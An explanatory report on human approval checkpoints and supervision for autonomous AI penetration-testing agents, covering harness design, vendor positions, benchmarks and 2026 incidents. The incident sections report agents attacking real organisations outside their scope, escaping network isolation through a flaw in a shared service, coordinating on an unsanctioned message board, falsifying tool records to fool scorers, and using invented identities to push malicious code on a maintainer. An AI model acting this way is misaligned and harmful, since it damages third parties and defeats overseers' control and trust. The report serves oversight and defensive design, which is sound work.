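# Human approval checkpoints in autonomous penetration testing, and how many engagements one supervisor can oversee

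## What is an autonomous penetration-testing agent, and where does a human come in?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's computer systems. Testers try to break in using methods a criminal might use, then report what they found so that the organisation can fix it. Testers have traditionally done this work by hand, with help from scanning tools. An autonomous penetration-testing agent is a program that uses a large language model to do much of the work instead. It chooses a step, runs a tool, interprets the output and repeats the process, for many hours if necessary. In some arrangements, a person approves particular actions before the agent takes them, while in others, a person watches and can stop the agent. The number of tests one person can supervise depends heavily on which arrangement is used.

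### Permission, scope and phases

The client's permission makes the attack lawful. Before testing starts, the client gives written authorisation that sets the scope, meaning the systems the testers may attack and the kinds of action they may take. Rules of engagement govern how they work within that scope. These typically cover the hours when testing may run, forbidden techniques (attacks that would knock a service offline are a common exclusion), whom to call if something breaks, and how to treat any confidential data the testers find. An engagement is one such test for one client, with an agreed scope and period. Testers must check the scope constantly because a client's network can connect to systems that the client has no authority to let them attack. For example, a client's server may hold a password that works on a supplier's system, whether or not the supplier has agreed to the test.

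*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 papers, divides a test into six phases. Testers first gather information about the target (reconnaissance) and scan it for vulnerabilities. They then use a weakness to get in (exploitation), turn an ordinary user's access into an administrator's (privilege escalation), and extend the attack from the first machine to others on the network (lateral movement). Finally, they write a report. Reconnaissance has less potential for damage because it mostly involves reading information, while exploitation, privilege escalation and lateral movement can change or break a system that the client's business depends on.

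Regulated tests add more procedure around this core. CBEST is the Bank of England's programme for testing financial firms with attacks that imitate real adversaries. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a sequence of scoping and procurement, threat intelligence, and then testing, which has its own planning, execution, assessment and review. It lists four parties: the regulator, a control group inside the tested firm, the intelligence provider and the testing provider. An agent's supervisor, the person who approves, redirects or stops it, would normally work for the testing provider, but some of the decisions belong to the client. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by CREST, a body that accredits security-testing firms, of 26 providers of such threat-led tests. Of the respondents, 62% thought autonomous testing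 actions needed the client's explicit approval, and 92% thought sending client information to an outside AI service did.

### The agent and its harness

An agent works in a cycle. The model receives an objective and a record of what the run has established so far, then produces a plan and requests a tool, such as a network scanner. Software runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which uses it to revise the plan and request the next tool. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the objective or its step limit.

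A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, handles everything else in the cycle, including giving the model tools, enforcing limits and keeping the log. The harness is also the right place for a checkpoint, a point at which the agent must stop until a human decides. A developer could write "ask before exploiting anything" into the model's instructions, but that checkpoint would work only if the model complied. The harness can enforce the checkpoint by withholding the tool until a human approves.

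*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the harness of the current autonomous version of PentestGPT, a widely cited research system. The harness has two model roles. One reads a digest of the run and selects a task, and the other carries out that task with the available tools. PentestGPT's developers call the first role the Supervisor, though no person fills it. Ordinary code, with no model in it, runs the loop between the two roles. It validates the plan before releasing a task and checks the returned evidence before updating the record. An observation counts as evidence only if it is an exact excerpt of real tool output, which keeps a model from entering a finding it has made up. The code also controls scope and retries, and determines when the job is complete. On the three practice targets in the main comparison, it allowed each run 30 or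 40 planning decisions and two attempts at a task.

A harness can and should block connections to addresses outside the scope without human approval, because the contract already specifies which addresses are allowed. Human judgement is more useful where the written rules do not settle the matter, for example when a permitted exploit might crash an old server that turns out to handle payments.

### Carrying out, approving, watching

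The human's job differs considerably between these systems. In the original PentestGPT, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, a person ran each command and passed the result back, because the system could not run anything itself. One model session kept the overall plan as a tree of tasks, another turned the chosen task into commands, and a third condensed the output.

Lovelace and colleagues ran this older design again in 2026 with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model. They described the human operator as "only an executor", who ran what the model proposed and returned the full output, including errors, but did not select actions, correct the model or change the plan. The operator stopped a command after 30 minutes, or sooner if its output showed a sustained pattern of failure, but never because the strategy looked unpromising.

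Such a protocol makes sense in an experiment, where an expert's corrections would make the model look more capable than it is, but it provides no oversight. Had the model proposed a command against the wrong machine, the protocol would have required the operator to run it. The operator took part in every action without deciding any of them. A working tester at the keyboard could refuse, and a good one probably would refuse something plainly dangerous, but the oversight would then come from the refusal, not from typing the command. Lovelace and colleagues call the older system "human-in-the-loop", as is common, but the term covers both running the model's commands and deciding whether to run them. In the stricter sense, a human is in the loop only if the agent cannot take a given action until that person approves it.

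XBOW's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, an undated article from a company that sells autonomous testing, gives a clear example of approval in that stricter sense. The agent finds possible ways in and prepares exploits. A human tester then checks them for validity and safety before letting the agent proceed. The reviewer doesn't have to take part in the execution, but must be able to refuse before the agent acts, and the harness must enforce that refusal.

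The alternative is to keep the human "on the loop", which means the agent acts by itself while a person follows its work and can intervene. XBOW describes its own product this way. Its agents work continuously, while human testers help to set the scope and guardrails, review results, take on the harder cases and otherwise step in only if needed. Watching does not slow the agent, but it protects the client only if the watcher notices trouble before the damage is done. XBOW also describes a "hybrid" model in which the agent tests on its own and people review the results afterwards. That review can improve a report but comes too late to prevent an outage, so it is better to count it as quality control.

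Which of these roles a supervisor plays depends more on the action than on the product. The same supervisor may approve exploits, only watch the scanning, and never see the thousands of small steps in between. This is one reason why a single grade for a product, such as one of the four autonomy levels in OWASP's Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard (APTS), leaves much of the supervisor's work unspecified.

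### From typed commands to unattended runs

He et al. trace four stages in the design of these agents since 2023. The earliest systems could only reason in text and relied on a person to carry out the actions. Developers then connected models directly to tools, and later divided the work among several cooperating agents. Most recently, they have trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practises on exercises whose success a program can check and training strengthens whatever worked. The number of papers rose from 2 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, with another 29 by June 2026.

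The early change from suggesting commands in text to running them with tools matters most for oversight. When a person had to type each command, they at least saw it before it ran, which was an accidental safeguard. The new design removed that step without adding a human decision in its place, so anyone who wanted human judgement had to build a checkpoint deliberately.

The newer systems' advantage is hard to measure. In the comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, the older PentestGPT finished one of three public practice machines and completed about half the subtasks on the two it failed. The autonomous version, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three. But the two versions differed in model, harness, memory and degree of autonomy, so the gap does not measure what autonomy contributed. Solutions for all three machines are also public and may have been in the models' training data.

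In late 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of AI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which it had planted no route to compromise (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI said the Astra models succeeded "without human help".

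Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that favoured the models: AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the agents reach internal systems they should have had to work towards. The article also reports that the agents received an objective "and nothing else". If so, Zero Energy had no equivalent of the rules of engagement. The result is strong evidence that an agent can get into a well-built network alone, but rather weak evidence about whether it would behave acceptably inside a client's.

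Running time matters as much for supervision as success rate does. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so one person watching from start to finish would need roughly two working shifts for the faster model and more than five for the slower. The median cost was $168 for the faster model and $429 for the slower. XBOW puts a traditional test at around $30,000, but that covers much more than one successful break-in, so the figures are not directly comparable. At prices like AISI's, the supervisor's time could easily become the most expensive part of a test.

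Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reached a less favourable view of agents after reviewing 111 experimental studies, according to *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026). Agents handle single stages well but have trouble moving from one to the next. They work from outdated information, attach a credential to the wrong machine, or take plausible output as proof that an action worked. On the PentestEval benchmark, the success rate for the whole sequence was 31%. Part of the contrast with Zero Energy is probably due to age, since the studies date from 2025 and 2026 and PentestEval from 2025. Design also matters. Incalmo, a research system that separates planning from execution by specialist agents, reached its targets in 37 of 40 test environments, while the best competing system did so in 3.

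The most worrying problem in that review for a supervisor is that agents lose track of authorisation along with everything else. An agent that has lost the correct record of which password belongs to which system may go out of scope without showing it in its own account of the run. The review therefore advises against letting one model both carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded. It also recommends that, before an agent tries any password it has found, there be a record of where the password came from and on which target the agent may use it.

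Commercial practice is well behind what the newest models can do. Pogorelec reports that 81% of the providers in CREST's survey use AI beyond experimentation. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about execution lets AI test autonomously, though one commercial provider does. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey of 158 practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, all respondents use AI-assisted tools, but more of them do so for scanning (74.1%), where a mistake does less harm, than for exploitation (36.7%) or the steps after a break-in (25.3%).

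### Two vendors, and where they actually differ

XBOW regards routine human checkpoints as a weakness. It says that checking each step slows a test dramatically and raises its cost, and that as AI advances the practice becomes less necessary and "can even turn into a liability". It argues that attackers who use AI do not pause for review, so an organisation that still depends on manual checkpoints will fall behind them.

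Terra Security's *The Human Behind the Machine*, also undated, takes the opposite view, that full autonomy is not yet possible without giving up accuracy or safety. An agent may fail to distinguish a test input from a business-critical transaction, and a technically valid step may still be unacceptable in a live system. Terra therefore assigns each target an experienced professional who approves intrusive attacks, and it holds a named expert responsible for every intrusive action.

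Terra and XBOW disagree less than their slogans suggest. Like XBOW, Terra rejects approval at every step, arguing that it slows the agent to human speed and turns the operator into a "click-through gate". XBOW keeps people in charge of scope and guardrails. They still disagree about whether the agent should wait for a person before taking intrusive actions, which are a fairly narrow class. Terra calls its model "human-on-the-loop", but its agent does wait for a person before those actions, which strictly speaking puts a human in the loop.

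XBOW's argument from the speed of attackers seems weak on this narrower point, because a tester, unlike an attacker, has a client and cares whether the payment system goes down. Attackers' speed is a reason to test more often, and waiting a few minutes for approval of a handful of risky exploits would hardly prevent that, provided someone is there to answer. If the supervisor is asleep or has twenty other engagements open, the wait becomes hours and XBOW's objection is stronger. XBOW also points to AI agents that validate findings before it reports them, but these check a result's accuracy after the testing agent has already acted. CREST's report may offer a better argument for fewer checkpoints, which is that approval delays alter the simulated attack and so can distort the measurement of how well the client detects and responds to an attack.

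Terra's case also has gaps. It depends on the expert noticing what the agent missed, and Terra offers customer testimonials but no measurements to show that this happens. Terra promises "no false positives" in one passage of its article, but a comparison table further down gives a false positive rate of about 10% for tests where the tester has limited or no inside knowledge of the system. The table also lists purely automated tools as having no governance, which conflicts with XBOW's description of its product's scope limits and guardrails.

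Working testers appear to favor caution. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* reports a survey that Cobalt, another testing company, published on 17 November 2026, using data it gathered in September with the research firm Omdia. Of the penetration testers who answered, 98% use AI "at least a little", but only 2% would be comfortable letting it "chain a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision". IT Brew doesn't say how many testers answered or how Cobalt found them, which is a serious limitation. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* describes a separate 2026 survey of 198 testers, all from the company's own community. It is unclear whether the November respondents came from the same pool.

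All three firms sell testing, and each firm's opinion matches its product. XBOW sells autonomous agents, and Terra sells agents with a named expert attached. Cobalt has a community of about 500 testers, and in July 2026 it launched an autonomous test in which those testers review the agent's plan and enforce the scope, as Help Net Security's *Cobalt adds Autonomous Pentest to scale application security testing* (2026) reports. Buyers also seem to have moved away from relying entirely on AI, though that evidence comes from Cobalt too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* reports that in Cobalt's surveys of about 450 security professionals, the share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026.

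The 2% figure is also limited evidence for choosing between XBOW's and Terra's approaches, because Cobalt asked about a multi-step attack with no supervision, which neither company proposes. The 98% who did not say they were comfortable with that could include testers who would be content to watch an agent and stop it when necessary, as well as testers who would insist on approving each exploit first. These two kinds of supervision would take very different amounts of a supervisor's time.

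## What has gone wrong that a human supervisor was meant to catch?

Approving exploits in advance is worth a supervisor's time only if the supervisor can recognise a bad one from what the agent shows. How likely that is depends on the type of failure. In most failures of an agent-run test, the agent goes out of scope, damages a system, exposes sensitive data, reports a false finding, or is misled by false evidence from the target.

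### What a person can see in advance

An agent leaves the scope when it acts on a system, or takes a kind of action, that the client has not authorised. In principle this is the easiest failure to detect in advance, because the agent's request includes a destination that the harness can check automatically. A supervisor is more useful when the real target is unclear, for example when the agent proposes to publish a file or write to someone outside the client's company.

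Damage means an outage, lost or altered data, or a change that the testers cannot undo. A supervisor can often see that an action could cause damage, but usually can't tell whether it will, because that depends on the age and load of a machine they may know only from a scan. Damage can also build up over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating generated so much activity on an internal service that it became unavailable. A reviewer judging requests one at a time could have missed the problem.

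An agent exposes sensitive data when it reads, copies or passes on confidential information beyond what the test requires. A supervisor can stop a transfer before it happens. Reading is harder to control, because often nobody on the testing side knows what a file contains until the agent opens it.

A false finding is a report of a weakness that isn't there, or a clean result for a system that has one. The harm comes when the client relies on the report, so there is time to check it first. The checker needs the raw evidence as well as the agent's description of it. Cheating is another reason to check. An agent that reaches its objective by cheating may have proved nothing about the weakness it was supposed to test, and AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

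False evidence from the target is the hardest of the five for a supervisor to notice, because the supervisor sees the same wrong information as the agent. A system may return wrong information by accident or because defenders have planted decoys. Believing it may do no harm in itself, but it can lead the agent to attack the wrong machine or write an inaccurate report.

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened in evaluations of what AI models can do, not in tests for paying clients. The evaluators had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards, and the published accounts describe no step at which a person approved the agents' actions. The cases therefore show what agents did without a checkpoint, but not how often a checkpoint works. The accounts are detailed enough to judge what might have stopped the agents, though those judgements are inferences unless a source is named.

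### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environment. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

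Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and attacked that company instead. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's production data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application.

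The main protection was the network's supposed isolation, which nobody had checked well enough. The models ran without the usual misuse filters and monitoring, and without real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. It identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest behaviour had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it disclosed the incidents had not noticed the behaviour either.

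Either a correct configuration or an enforced limit that let the agents connect only to the exercise's machines would have kept all six runs from reaching a real company. Anthropic lists validating the internet connections and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

An approval step would have been less dependable. A reviewer who also believed the network was sealed would have seen Opus 4.7 ask to attack a company with the right name, and would probably have approved the request. The other two cases look easier to catch. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to open an account on the registry, at one point trying to obtain money, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would likely have realized from this that it was no longer just an exercise. A scan of 9,000 targets would also look odd in an exercise with only one target.

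The models' own judgement was an unreliable safeguard. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then again concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model stopped once it realised that the machine it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

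The comparison also transfers poorly to penetration testing, where the client's systems are real and the agent is supposed to attack them. The agent has to recognise when a real system belongs to somebody else, which the internal model did only after it had broken in.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to a model alignment failure. That seems a fair account of how they began, but less fair for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued. In a later assessment, Anthropic counts four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. This time a first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found no further case of similar or worse severity. Human reviewers could not have read anywhere near that many transcripts, and the search took place after the damage.

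### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is more troubling for human oversight because its staff received warnings and investigated them. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can develop working exploits, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the following sequence of events.

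| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet during training runs | An internal team observed instances of disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the evaluation; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had already taken over | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and withdrew the agents' credentials |
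| 7 July | Started new evaluation runs | Staff allowed cyber evaluations to resume |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, compromised parts of Hugging Face | No response recorded |
| 19–20 July | Extended their access inside OpenAI's own infrastructure | Staff investigated a new alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

The alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they returned to the internet. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI's staff, who did not yet know that their own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

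Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes, in milder terms, that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages passing between agents.

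In these cases, the decision on 27 June comes closest to a supervisor's decision. People had linked an alert to the right evaluation, and they let the evaluation run. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, which grew out of runs that started later. There would have been a better chance of preventing it if the evaluations had stayed closed after 5 July until someone had worked out what the agents were telling each other.

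An enforced network limit was in place, but the agents got past it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a shared internal service that they were allowed to use. Better configuration might have narrowed this route, but it could not have removed the flaw. OpenAI now says that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust, and it is adding independent layers of network control. A testing firm could face a similar risk if a service inside the permitted zone can reach something outside it.

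After the incident, OpenAI also tested an approval step, the "auto-review" mode in one of its products. In this mode, a second model examines requests that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and a person must still decide on flagged requests that go to the user.

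That person would have struggled to supervise so many agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or about nine a minute. A human supervisor could not have read them all, let alone judged the actions behind them. Approval would probably have helped only if the harness had refused whole classes of action by default and sent the few exceptions to a person.

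METR's investigators also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Telling agents to stay in scope is therefore not enough, although it may help a great deal. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI found that its commercial product's harness and instructions could cut the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure by more than 99%.

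Impossible tasks were an important cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and find the board. An agent testing a well-defended client could be in much the same position, with an objective and no permitted way to reach it. A long run without progress may therefore be a better reason for a supervisor to check on an agent than any single request.

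The records a supervisor reads may also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had created false records of tool use. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out having missed more extensive falsification, partly because it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. But OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two organisations may be describing different records, but neither explains the difference.

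PentestGPT's sensible rule that evidence must match real tool output would not protect against an agent that had learned to alter that output. The harness therefore needs to keep its log where the agent cannot access it.

### AISI's 122 runs, and a later simulation

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

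In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained line of activity. In the most serious episode, that agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

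The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. General security monitoring then detected an unusual data transfer, and AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The evaluation had no live monitoring designed for it. AISI says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner and is now introducing it.

Correcting the configuration would have helped less here than in Anthropic's case, because the open connection was intentional. A mistake in the task prompt led the agent, in a number of runs, to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. A fine-grained network limit, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations, would probably have prevented much of the behaviour. The limit would have had to control what the agent did on each site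 as well as which sites it reached, because a public code-hosting service is both a normal source of tools and the place where this agent caused trouble.

An approval step would very likely have stopped the worst actions. A supervisor who saw that an agent was about to create a false identity or write to a stranger would hardly need specialist knowledge to refuse. The maintainer's code review was in effect a checkpoint, and it worked even though the agent was trying to deceive the reviewer. AISI cautions, however, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

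In a later evaluation, which AISI announced on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on.

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra reports that, in the company's own evaluations, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be true, because an overall rate can fall while one kind of violation becomes more common. AISI's result is probably more relevant to a supervisor of penetration tests, since it concerns unsanctioned attacks in particular. But it comes from simulations and doesn't predict what would happen on a client's network.

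OpenAI warns that models of Astra's class could evade the automated monitors that read their reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try.

### When the target returns false evidence

A supervisor could have stopped many of the actions in these incidents by looking at the right request in time. Checking requests is much less likely to work when the target has deceived the agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such deception in 450 tests on Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate weaknesses. The tests used five models from different providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

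The tests were 225 matched pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the agent saw the shop's true responses. In the other, software between the agent and the shop replaced certain responses with false ones after the shop had processed the request. The weakness was still there, and the agent had at least one way to find the truth. Chen and colleagues counted a run as a success, which they call grounded verification, only if the agent obtained real evidence of the weakness, reported it, and had a record that supported the claim.

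| Weakness to confirm | False evidence | Success with true responses | Success with false responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the shop can run as a database command (SQL injection) | Each matching proof of success appears as a failure or an empty result | 44.0% | 0% |
| One customer can read another's basket | The first two readings show the basket as the customer's own | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token contains a password hash (a scrambled form of the password) | The first token leaves it out | 84.0% | 58.7% |

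The result was most striking for SQL injection, where all five models' success rates fell to zero with false responses, from between 26.7% and 60.0% with true ones. The agents kept trying, and the typical run with false responses had 14 more actions than its counterpart and nine more repeated actions. The agent changed its approach in 19 of the 75 deceived runs, but none of those 19 recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help.

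In the SQL injection test, the false response came back every time the agent made a matching request, whereas in the other two tests it appeared only once or twice. That persistence could account for much of the difference in results, so the study doesn't show that agents handle false evidence about SQL injection especially badly. The study also covers only one practice application and limits each run to 40 or 70 tool calls, and agents might recover more often in longer runs. Even with true responses, though, the agents succeeded less than half the time in two of the three tasks.

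These deceptions hid real weaknesses, so the final report is likely to omit them. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary would be told that it had tested the login form thoroughly and found nothing, and the high number of attempts would make this more convincing. Reading the raw responses might not help, because they contain the false evidence. The supervisor would need a check that does not depend on those responses, such as a test by a different route or the client's own record of what the server did.

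## Do human interventions improve an agent's results?

A supervisor may save the client from an outage by refusing a dangerous exploit. Separately, a supervisor may help the agent find more weaknesses or report fewer false ones. Researchers usually measure this second benefit by giving agents similar targets with and without human help and counting the successes. Most of these experiments used practice machines where an outage would hurt nobody, so they don't show whether a human makes a test safer.

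### AutoPenBench

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent working alone with one that a person assisted. The benchmark has 33 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must exploit a weakness to read hidden text, called the flag. Twenty-two tasks resemble exercises from a security course, and the other 11 use publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024 in real software.

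The benchmark also gives credit for partial progress. Each task has a list of milestones, such as identifying the target machine or gaining administrator access, and the researchers group these into broader stages such as discovery and exploitation. GPT-4o reads each run's log to determine which milestones the agent reached, and a person can correct its mistakes. The progress rate is the share of milestones reached.

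Both agents used GPT-4o. At each step, the autonomous agent summarised the run so far, reasoned about the last result and chose a command. It had up to 30 steps on an exercise or 60 on a real vulnerability. The assisted agent worked the same way within a sub-task, but a person set the sub-tasks one at a time, using the agent's report on each to choose the next. Published examples of sub-tasks include "Find the flag" and a message that the agent had failed to become administrator and should correct its mistake. The person therefore planned the attack and corrected errors, but did not approve individual commands.

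| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The gain was largest on the real vulnerabilities. The assisted agent identified the weakness in all 11 of those tasks, while the autonomous agent identified it in only about half, partly because it relied on a scanner's description of a service instead of examining the service itself. On failed tasks, the assisted agent's progress rate averaged 53%, against 39% for the autonomous agent.

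The person may not account for all of this gain. After each sub-task, the harness cleared the assisted agent's memory and kept only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues count this as an advantage because the model had less irrelevant text to read, but software could clear the memory without a human. The researchers also had a worked solution for each task, and anyone who knows the solution can set better sub-tasks than a tester on an unfamiliar network.

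The result is also old. *xOffense* (2025) describes an autonomous system built on a model fine-tuned for penetration testing. According to Wizwand's leaderboard *Autonomous Pentesting on AutoPenBench*, it solved 24 of the 33 tasks alone, three more than GPT-4o solved with a person's help. On the real vulnerabilities, though, it solved six, while the assisted agent solved eight.

Newer models can do much harder work unaided. On the exploit-writing benchmark introduced in *ExploitGym*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 instances and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 120. Benchmark scores can overstate a system's ability, however. In *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, Cobalt says it reached that score with a specially tuned configuration that it will not use in its product, and warns that published challenges end up in models' training data. Human help would probably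 improve a current model's results on AutoPenBench less than it did in 2024, but how much less is unclear without repeating the human-assisted test.

### Why the PentestGPT comparison doesn't settle the question

In the 2026 comparison of two versions of PentestGPT, the version with a person at the keyboard did worse, but that person only ran the model's commands. The comparison therefore tests models and harnesses, and provides no evidence on whether human judgement improves results.

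The autonomous version was also much faster. On Bob, one of the two machines the older version failed on, Lovelace and colleagues found that the autonomous version took about 27 minutes on average, while the older version had spent 156 minutes on reasoning alone by the time it stalled.

Much of the newer version's advantage may come from its model. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal (2026) found that the same plain coding agent did substantially better with newer models. Dhakal recommends comparing a new design with a plain agent on the same model before crediting the design. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that its automated system succeeded in 84% of attempts on seven vulnerable services, compared with 19% for PentestGPT. The paper presents the system as a way to rely less on human intervention, but its comparison doesn't isolate the human's contribution either.

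The failed runs show more about where a person might help. In the three stalls that Lovelace and colleagues reviewed, the agent had found evidence of a way forward but didn't act on it. In one, the name of a file was the password, but the agent tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten cycles guessing. A tester reading along might well have noticed the mistake, but the protocol didn't allow the operator to point it out.

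Newer models can get stuck too. Lovelace and colleagues also ran the autonomous version three times with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a longer target, and each run used up its 60 planning decisions without getting in. The agent kept dividing the same two services into more things to list and test, even though it had not forgotten its earlier findings. In two of the runs, the final record contains no attempt at exploitation. The study did not test the seemingly obvious intervention of telling the agent to pick one promising idea and try it. Lovelace and colleagues suggest that software might do this by limiting repeated effort and forcing a change of approach.

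### What a short hint can repair

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, measured how one-line hints affected an agent's performance on 12 practice machines. On each machine, the agent started as an ordinary user and had to become administrator. Each hint, such as "there might be some bad sudo binaries", pointed to the right part of the system but gave no command.

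With the hint, GPT-4o solved eight cases instead of five. Two small models that can run on a single consumer graphics card barely improved. Llama 3.1 8B went from one case to two, and Qwen2.5 7B stayed at one. Qwen2.5 often found the place the hint pointed to but didn't know what to do there. The researchers then added software aids, including reference material, a checklist and a step for analysing each result. The aids alone helped the small models only a little, but with both the aids and the hint, each model solved eight cases. A hint seems to help only an agent that already has the knowledge to use it. A case counts as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three runs, so these figures are somewhat high.

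Human testers also benefit. In earlier work on the same machines, a professional's success rate rose from 75% to 91% with hints. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) also tested hints that a model extracted automatically from a scanning tool's output, and found them useful but less effective than high-level guidance. The automatic hints tended to keep the agent on familiar attacks, while high-level guidance led it to try new kinds.

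A person can also supply the whole plan. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed all 9 tasks that an expert had defined, but only 5 of 20 when it worked fully autonomously. GPT-5.1 succeeded 100% of the time with the expert's plan and 20% without it. Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the plan (33%) than without it (36%). The two conditions had different numbers of tasks, so these percentages are roughly comparable at best.

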